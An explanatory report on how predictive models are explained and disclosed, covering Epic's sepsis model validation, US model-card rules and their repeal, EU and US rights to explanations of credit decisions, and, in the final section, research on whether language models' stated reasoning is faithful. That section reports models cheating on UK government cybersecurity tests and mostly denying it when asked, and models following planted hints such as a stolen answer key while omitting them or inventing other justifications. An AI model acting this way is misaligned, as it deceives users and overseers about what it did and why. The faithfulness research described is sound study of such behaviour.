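Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The old model ran silently in the background on the same patients. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

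| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and on every measure. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01. (The researchers' source for Epic's figures was a Microsoft Teams meeting with two of its staff.)

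Most alerts were still false alarms, largely because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 had sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people, so only 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four, but a larger share of alerts were correct at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

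These figures count each patient once. If staff responded to every high score, they would need 24 to 69 checks, depending on the hospital, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts.

The thresholds matter to a hospital at least as much as the AUROC. Because the model is trained locally, a score of 14 means something different at Michigan than at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send its nurses too many alerts.

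The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If those cases counted as missed, Michigan's sensitivity would be about 42%. Counting them that way is probably too harsh, since many of these patients arrived seriously ill and staff may not have needed an alert.

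The first version may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, so a model that raises its score in response can look accurate without giving them new information. To check the second version for this problem, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first showed suspicion, such as by ordering antibiotics or a blood culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

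Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found similar problems in other Epic models. It pooled outside tests of five models, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments. Their performance in real hospitals varied widely and was lower than Epic had reported.

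### The 31 source attributes

The US health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies medical records software. In January 2024 it published the HTI-1 rule, which sets out what users of certified software must be able to find out about predictive tools. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

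The rule covers any technology that supports decisions with predictions, classifications or recommendations based on patterns in training data. Both versions of the sepsis model fit this definition. From January 2025, vendors had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each such tool, in a format ONC also called a model card. The table below lists some of them, with examples of what a card for the second sepsis model could contain at Michigan. The examples are based on the 2026 study, not Epic's own card.

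| Subject | What the rule asked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | Warns staff that an adult patient may be developing sepsis |
| Cautions | Known risks, limits and unsuitable uses | First-hour scores are unreliable without a blood count |
| Training data | Who was included, and how relevant they are to the patients the tool will be used on | Past adult inpatients at this hospital |
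| Validation | Who tested the tool elsewhere, where and with what results | AUROC of 0.85 to 0.92 at three other health systems |
| Maintenance | How often the tool is checked and updated, and its results on local data | AUROC of 0.82 here; 13% of alerted patients had sepsis |

The last row would be the most useful to Michigan's staff, but it was among the easiest to leave empty because vendors could mark some attributes as unavailable, including outside validation and results on local data. A vendor could therefore comply with a card that described the training data in detail but didn't show how well the model worked at the hospital using it.

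Vendors had to write the card in plain language, but they did not have to show it directly on the screen. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that they could instead put it behind a further click or a link. The rule gave patients no right to see it.

A hospital may use dozens of tools from other companies inside one records system, and under ONC's rule the records vendor's duties depended on who supplied each tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that a vendor that offered a predictive tool as part of its certified product had to provide the attributes even if another company had developed it. If the hospital bought or built the tool separately, the vendor only had to provide fields where the hospital could enter the information. The hospital then had to get that information from the developer through its contract, as a bank does.

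### The removal of the requirement

In December 2025 ONC proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would delete the model card requirement, which would have lasted almost exactly two years. ONC argued that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful, and it cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

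ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. It dropped much of its original plan and removed only 14 criteria, but it kept the part of that plan about model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that vendors also no longer have to show that they manage the risks of their predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, confirms that the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026.

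Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, and the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care.

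The government values the savings from the whole rule at $108.1 million a year. If they continue forever and each future year is discounted at 7%, they are worth

108.1 / 0.07 ≈ $1,544 million

today, close to the official total of $1.55 billion. The model cards account for only part of this, so the total does not show whether they were worth what they cost.

A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor such tools, rather than clinicians at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic also says that many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review of devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule to cover them. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of records software, was pleased with the final rule overall, though its short statement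 does not mention model cards.

ONC may well be right about clinicians, since a nurse with six patients and an alert on the screen is unlikely to stop to read about the training data. But this is a weak reason to end vendors' duty to provide the information at all, because hospital committees may still need it. ONC could have kept the information available to those committees and dropped only the requirement to include it in the software clinicians use, which would also have removed some of the cost.

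### Whether clinicians use information about a model

There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians open model cards or what they do afterwards. Researchers have more thoroughly tested whether information about a single prediction helps.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked them to diagnose the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

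The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have made the faults visible, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians therefore tended to follow a bad model even when a heat map showed that it was relying on the wrong part of the image. Model cards may still help, because a card could say outright that the model diagnoses pneumonia too often in older patients, whereas clinicians have to work out from a heat map that something is wrong. The finding suggests that hospitals should look for such faults before a tool reaches the ward, because the clinicians using it may not notice them.

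Many hospitals don't check their predictive models on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals in Health Affairs. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got the models from their records vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. The rest relied on what the vendor or others had found elsewhere.

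### How it works, or how well it works here

Users may want to know how a model works or how well it works on their own patients. The two versions of the sepsis model show that information about one is a poor substitute for information about the other. The first version was easier to understand, but the second was more accurate at all four health systems in the 2026 study.

A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor would benefit from knowing that about one alert in eight at this hospital is right and that the model misses four cases in ten, so a low score is no reason to ignore a patient who looks ill. This information would fit on the alert itself, and the nurse would have no use for the model's weights.

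The hospital's specialists have more use for details of how the model works, though the list of inputs mainly helps them decide what to test. If the list includes antibiotics, they can test whether the model is relying on doctors' decisions. If accuracy drops after the laboratory changes how it records a result, they need to know whether the model uses that result.

Local training makes a vendor's general description even less informative. Each hospital that trains the second version on its own patients gets a different model, so Epic can describe the method but cannot know how well each model works without that hospital's data.

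Small hospitals will find it hard to measure this themselves. Suppose a hospital has 40 sepsis cases a year and the model catches 24 of them, or 60%. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 7.7 percentage points,

so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Michigan had 1,345 cases in four months and could narrow the range to between 57% and 62%. A small hospital could wait several years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed, or pool its results with similar hospitals through the vendor, as banks that share a credit scorer could.

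With the federal requirement gone, hospitals will have to ask for such help in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements, request them again with each update and keep records of overridden alerts. If a hospital has to choose, it would do better to insist on help with local testing than on a complete card. Under the new rule, vendors can still publish the cards they have already written, and keeping them up to date would cost much less than writing them did.

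## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

The federal rule on model cards gave hospital patients no right to see them. People in the European Union have stronger rights when a company makes an automated decision about them. The leading case on how much they can learn about such a decision began when an operator refused someone a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

An Austrian phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) did not rate her as creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

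D&B had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that she could not work out from this how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then went to court herself.

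The Vienna court that heard the second case saw signs that D&B's information was wrong as well as incomplete. The score D&B had sent CK suggested very good credit, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought that D&B should disclose at least the data it had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether the law required this much disclosure.

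### What the Court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects.

D&B had calculated the score and the phone operator had refused the contract, so each might have blamed the other. The CJEU had largely resolved this problem in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the Court held that a credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation to people who have never been its customers. If a bank's staff treat the score as one consideration among several, the right to an explanation may not apply.

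On February 27, 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data D&B used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must provide an adequate explanation even if its model is complicated.

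The Court reasoned that people need the information to exercise their GDPR rights to give their own view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. A statistician could use a formula to recalculate CK's score, but CK herself might still not know whether her address or her age had led to the refusal.

The CJEU also suggested that it could be enough for D&B to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It is useful even for facts that nobody can change. If CK learned that a man with the same record would have passed, she could use that to contest the decision.

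The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, because a judge who has the formula can check whether the explanation matches it. That check matters when a company has told someone that her credit is very good and told a phone operator the opposite.

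It is also slow, and few people will pursue a case for years over €10 a month. More than five years passed between the federal court's ruling and the CJEU's, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still had to decide the dispute.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would make it easier for companies to use fully automated decisions when entering into contracts. It would also let companies refuse access requests they consider abusive, including some made for purposes other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Workers such as Uber drivers have used access requests to defend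 their rights at work.

Member states have resisted parts of the package. *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that in March 2026 they were discussing a draft without the change to automated decisions. They agreed on their negotiating position on October 21. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, on which the right of access depends. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The right remains as the Court described it until the two sides agree on a text.

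### Article 86 and the American refusal letter

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, in the Commission's consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including credit scorers, if the decision seriously affects a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

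Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it should help a customer whose loan officer looked at the score before making their own decision. The GDPR may not help in that case. However, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, this condition is likely to limit its practical effect.

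Article 86 formally applies already, because the Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, and the amendments published on EUR-Lex in July did not postpone it. They did postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, including the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system, in the legal sense, until that rule takes effect. A refused customer could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to.

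After December 2027, banks may have another argument against having to give an explanation. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same model. Read literally, the exemption would also free a bank with an old, unchanged credit scorer from Article 86.

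BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks the EU for guidelines on these explanations. BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, wants companies to explain serious decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. It also thinks an explanation should let people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. That goes well beyond "the main elements of the decision", and a bank is unlikely to disclose voluntarily that it didn't check its data. But BEUC reasons much as the CJEU does that a right to complain is of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds for a complaint.

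American credit law is narrower, but the explanation usually arrives without a court case.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Solely automated ones with serious effects | Those based on most listed high-risk systems, with serious effects | Refusals of credit, with or without AI |
| Who explains? | The company responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
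| What must it explain? | The procedure and principles it actually applied | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
| Does the person have to ask? | Yes, for an explanation of their own case | Yes | Only if the lender sends a notice of the right to ask |

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they must give customers specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms, and that they cannot use a model's opacity as an excuse. In a 2023 circular, it warned them not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

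They were among 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which notes that the bureau did not dispute anything in them and planned to review whether to reinstate some. Lenders and customers have lost the bureau's clearest statement of the rule, but the statute, the regulation and the official commentary still apply, so a bank that wrote "the algorithm decided" would break the law now, as it would have in 2022.

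### Two true reasons for one refusal

Even a lender that wants to be honest has to choose among several true explanations. Suppose it uses this model, with a pass mark of 40:

score = 2 × income in thousands + years at address − 3 × missed payments.

An applicant who earns 20,000, has lived at her address for one year and has missed two payments scores 40 + 1 − 6 = 35, so the lender refuses her. To find the main reason, the lender has to compare her with someone. The last two rows show how many points each fact costs her in two different comparisons:

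| | Income | Years at address | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20,000 | 1 | 2 | 35 |
| Average applicant | 30,000 | 4 | 1 | 61 |
| Applicant who only just passed | 21,000 | 2 | 0 | 44 |
| Difference from the average, in points | −20 | −3 | −3 | −26 |
| Difference from the one who just passed, in points | −2 | −1 | −6 | −9 |

The first reason in her refusal letter would be her income if she were compared with the average applicant, but her missed payments if she were compared with the applicant who only just passed. The reasons differ even though the model is simple and fully visible and both calculations are correct.

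American lenders have this choice because the CFPB's commentary lets them compare an applicant with all applicants or with those at or just above the pass mark. Two lenders with the same model could lawfully give her different main reasons. The comparison with people near the pass mark seems more useful to her, because the other would mainly show that she earns less than most applicants, which she probably knew.

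A counterfactual explanation avoids comparing her with other people. If she earned 2,500 more, she would gain five points and reach exactly 40. Five more years at her address would also be enough, and so would a clean payment record, which would bring her to 41. The lender could truthfully mention any of these, so it still has to choose. A pay rise may be the most practical advice, but if the lender has her payment record wrong, she needs to hear that a clean record would have been enough.

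### Shapley values

With a weighted sum, the lender can find each fact's contribution by subtraction. A neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees has no list of points for each fact, so the lender needs a post-hoc method, a separate procedure that explains the model's output afterwards. One popular family of these methods uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

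The method starts with a comparison person and changes their facts, one at a time, to the applicant's. After each change it records how far the score moves. It repeats this for every possible order of changes and averages the results:

contribution of a fact = average, over all orders, of (score just after changing it − score just before).

In the model above, the order makes no difference. Changing the average applicant's income to the refused applicant's always subtracts 20 points, so the Shapley values match the figures in the table.

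The order in which the method changes the facts matters when they interact. Here, a hidden penalty takes ten points from people who have recently both moved and changed jobs. If the comparison person has done neither, the whole penalty is attributed to whichever fact the method changes second, so averaging over the two orders attributes five points to each.

That is a reasonable way to split the penalty, but an applicant could easily misread it. If a letter attributed five points to her move, she might think she would have scored five points higher if she hadn't moved, when she would have scored ten higher.

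With Shapley's averaging, the lender must still choose whether to compare her with average or marginal applicants. If the comparison person had also moved but kept the same job, the new job would account for all ten points and the move for none. The choice is now inside a piece of software, where the customer is less likely to notice it.

Twenty facts can change in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, so for most complex models the software estimates the average from a sample or uses a shortcut. It also mixes two people's facts, so it may give the model an impossible person, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at one address for thirty years, and the model's output for that person may be meaningless. Some versions of the method avoid impossible people by accounting for which facts usually go together, but they can then give points to a fact that the model never uses.

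### How post-hoc explanations fared in tests

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six post-hoc explanation methods on four datasets, including one on credit. They checked whether two methods listed the same top factors for a prediction, ranked them in the same order and showed the same factors raising or lowering the result. The methods often gave different answers. Data scientists who had to decide between conflicting explanations tended to use rules of thumb, such as preferring the one that matched their intuition.

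The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the example, income and missed payments were both correct answers to slightly different questions. Another question is how strongly the score reacts to a small change, and the ranking from a method that measures this can depend on whether income is in thousands of euros or in single euros. A customer who receives "main reason: income" cannot tell which question the lender asked.

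An explanation can also fail by having little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps meant to show which parts of an image led a model to its answer. They replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers and checked whether the heat maps changed. With some methods, the maps hardly changed. These maps looked convincing because they mostly traced the outlines of objects in the image, but they depended little on what the model had learned. Other methods, including a simple one based on the model's sensitivity to each pixel, passed the test.

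Passing a randomization test does little to guarantee that an explanation is informative. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, showed that uninformative explanation maps can score highly on this kind of test. It is best at catching explanation methods that ignore the model. A lender could run a similar test by scrambling its scoring model and checking whether its refusal letters change.

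Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods whose contributions add up to the total difference in score and that explain a sum of two models by adding the explanations for each. Shapley-based methods have both properties. For models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score.

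They can still work despite the theorem, and for a weighted sum they work perfectly. But a user who has only the contributions can't tell whether a given case is one of the failures. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For a refused applicant, this means trying higher incomes until the model accepts her, which would give the counterfactual that the CJEU suggested.

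All these tests assume that the company wants to give a good explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) drop that assumption in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A lender would usually prefer that a customer who contests a refusal give up, and the lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group. A lender with unreliable payment records might prefer to blame the applicant's income, because she is less likely to dispute it. The letter would be true, but she would never learn that a different explanation would also have been true. Other researchers have shown that companies can also produce explanations that conceal the real basis of a model's decisions.

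Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for meeting legal duties to explain decisions, and that other measures would often serve the law's aims better. This seems too strong for simple models, where a regulator could remove most of the ambiguity by prescribing the comparison group. They have a good case for complex models. The CJEU requires an explanation of what the company "actually applied", and a lender that relies on a post-hoc method may not know whether its explanation does this. Someone with access to the model has to check, so the Court's procedure for trade secrets is more important than it first appears.

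### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for such decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, a customer cannot tell whether hers is among the other 10%.

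Companies usually answer that they would lose accuracy, which Rudin calls a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as income or past convictions. She argues that when many different models fit such data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that can take more than 130 facts into account and that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues found that a short list of rules using only age, sex and the number of earlier offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

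A defendant can read those rules and object to them. For example, one rule treats young men differently from young women, which many people would consider unfair. When a model uses 130 inputs and a secret formula, a defendant will find it hard to notice even that a clerk has typed in the wrong number. A simple model can be just as unfair as a complex one, but people can see which rules to dispute.

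She proposes that companies should not use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. As a milder alternative, they could report how accurate the best interpretable model was. This would be little extra work for banks that already build a second, simpler model to check their vendor's model, and it would give a figure for each product in place of a general dispute about accuracy.

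The figure would not always support Rudin's view. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, was more accurate than the simpler first one, although hospitals had also trained the new model on their own patients, and a simple model trained the same way might have closed some of the gap. For images and free text, simple models built directly on the raw data do much worse. Rudin and others have developed neural networks that explain a classification by showing similar parts of known images, but people can follow only some of what such a network does.

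Small differences in accuracy can also matter to customers. If a lender decides 200,000 applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy is 2,000 decisions, some of them refusals of people who would have repaid. Those people might reasonably prefer a loan from a model nobody understands to a clear explanation of their refusal. Rudin's argument is strongest where a simple model is about as accurate as a complex one, which may well be common with credit data because they consist largely of meaningful facts.

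Even with a simple model, it can be unclear which reason belongs in the letter, as the case of the refused applicant with 35 points shows. But if the lender gave her the list of points, she could make both comparisons herself. The CJEU ruled out "a complex mathematical formula" as an explanation, but a three-line scorecard with a sentence of advice would probably satisfy the court.

### Contesting a decision with an imperfect explanation

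The other main reply to Rudin, and to Bordt and colleagues, is that an explanation can be useful without faithfully describing the whole model. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that people mostly want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. A statement such as "you would have passed with 2,500 more" can, they argued, help with all three while the company keeps its model secret. A customer or a court can also test the statement by submitting the higher income, but they can't test a list of Shapley values this way.

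An inexact ranking of reasons can also be good enough. If the applicant has never missed a payment, she will know something is wrong when the letter mentions missed payments, even if it lists the reasons in the wrong order. But she could miss the error if the letter leaves it out. If a lender compared her with the average applicant and reported only the largest difference, it would tell her about her income, and the false record of missed payments would stay on file and cause the next refusal.

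The data the lender used are more reliable for finding errors of this kind than any explanation of how it used them. The lender can list the data without a post-hoc method, so there is no comparison group to choose and little room for disagreement. In the EU, the GDPR's general right of access already covers such data, as the CJEU pointed out in CK's case. An American who is refused because of a credit report can get a free copy of the report, but it won't include any other data the lender's model used. If the refusal letter gave the number of missed payments as well as naming the factor, a customer who had missed one and saw "two" would know what to dispute.

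## Whether a language model's stated reasoning explains its answer

A credit scorer returns a number, so a lender needs a separate method, such as Shapley values, to find out how each input affected it. A language model can write out its reasons. Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application and the bank's lending rules. Before recommending a refusal, the model writes that the applicant has missed two payments and that the rules allow only one. This text, called the model's chain of thought, looks like a good answer to the OECD's question about whether users can understand a model's outputs, because it is in plain language, concerns this applicant and comes before the recommendation.

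A language model's stated reasoning can affect its answer only if the model writes the reasoning first. The model writes one token at a time, does a limited amount of calculation for each, and uses everything it has written as input for the next. The text can therefore hold intermediate results, as paper does for someone doing long division. If a model writes "two missed payments" before refusing an application, and the refusal depends on those words, they are part of its cause. But the text does not show the calculation behind each token. The applicant's address may have tipped that calculation towards refusal before the model wrote anything about payments.

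### Which text the user gets

A provider that offers "explanations" could mean any of four texts:

| Text | When the model writes it | Main weakness as an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Before the answer | May leave out something that affected the answer |
| Summary of the chain of thought | After the reasoning it summarises | May also drop things that the raw text included |
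| Reasons given in the answer | After the reasoning | May differ from the reasons in the chain of thought |
| Explanation on request | After the answer | May be a new account, written without the original reasoning |

Users of closed models often cannot get the raw text of the model's reasoning. A survey in *Beyond Training* (2026) found that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's settings included the full text, a summary written by a model, and no reasoning at all, which was the default for its Fable and Mythos models.

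Companies have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning. A competitor could train its own model on the text. A developer that expects customers to read the reasoning may also be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which could make it less informative. Both reasons are weaker when a bank or a regulator needs to check a disputed decision and would keep the text confidential.

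Explanations on request are the least reliable of the four. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), published in July 2026, reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. All five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when researchers asked. A model is probably more likely to give a false answer about cheating than about a loan, but a loan officer who asks a chatbot why it refused an applicant will get a fluent reply whether or not it is true.

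### Planting a reason and looking for it

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. Researchers can test this by adding something to the prompt that changes a model's answer and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this method in 2023. They biased their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, as Young describes in *Lie to Me* (2026). The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the bias.

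In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (May 2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and tested whether models trained to reason at length would mention them. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training led a model to use hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

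Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each trial had four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. If it does, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

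The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from a stolen answer key. The five hints that consisted of added text changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 trials, or about a third. The sixth only reordered the options and had little effect. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and it classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 trials.

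*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines how two models responded to one question, which asked what percentage of Americans in 2019 thought it very important to have free media without government censorship. The question came with a hint claiming that unauthorised access to the answer key had shown the answer to be B, 60%. Every hint in the study pointed to a wrong answer, so B was wrong.

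GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, repeated the claim about the answer key in its reasoning and concluded that it should choose B. Its visible answer was only the letter B. DeepSeek-R1 also disclosed the hint in its reasoning and chose B, but its visible answer attributed the 60% to the hint about unauthorised access. A user who saw only the answers would have had grounds to distrust only DeepSeek-R1's.

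Young measured this second kind of omission by searching the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint:

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Hint appears in the reasoning but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
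| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

The four models with the highest figures in both columns have the most informative reasoning of the twelve, but their answers omit the hint most often. A provider could therefore truthfully report a high disclosure rate for a model even if users who see only its answers learn almost nothing about the hint's influence. Across all the models, someone who read the reasoning would have found the hint in 88% of influenced cases, while someone who read only the answers would have found it in 33%. In 12% of influenced cases, the hint appeared in neither.

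Many of the answers that omitted the hint gave only the letter of the chosen option, so they didn't mislead anyone about the reasons, but some gave misleading explanations. In a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained medical evidence for option B, but the model followed a hint and chose D. Its answer then defended D with an argument about diluted urine that was not in its reasoning. A refusal letter written this way would give the customer a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

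### How far to trust a disclosure rate

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 75% in the other. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed between the studies, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledging a hint.

The scoring method alone can change a disclosure rate substantially. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave disclosure rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest counted a case only if the stated reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint, so a passing mention was not enough. For Qwen3.5-27B, the strictest and most generous methods differed by 30.6 percentage points, enough to move it from seventh place to first. Readers therefore learn little from a provider's published percentage unless the provider also publishes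 its scoring rule.

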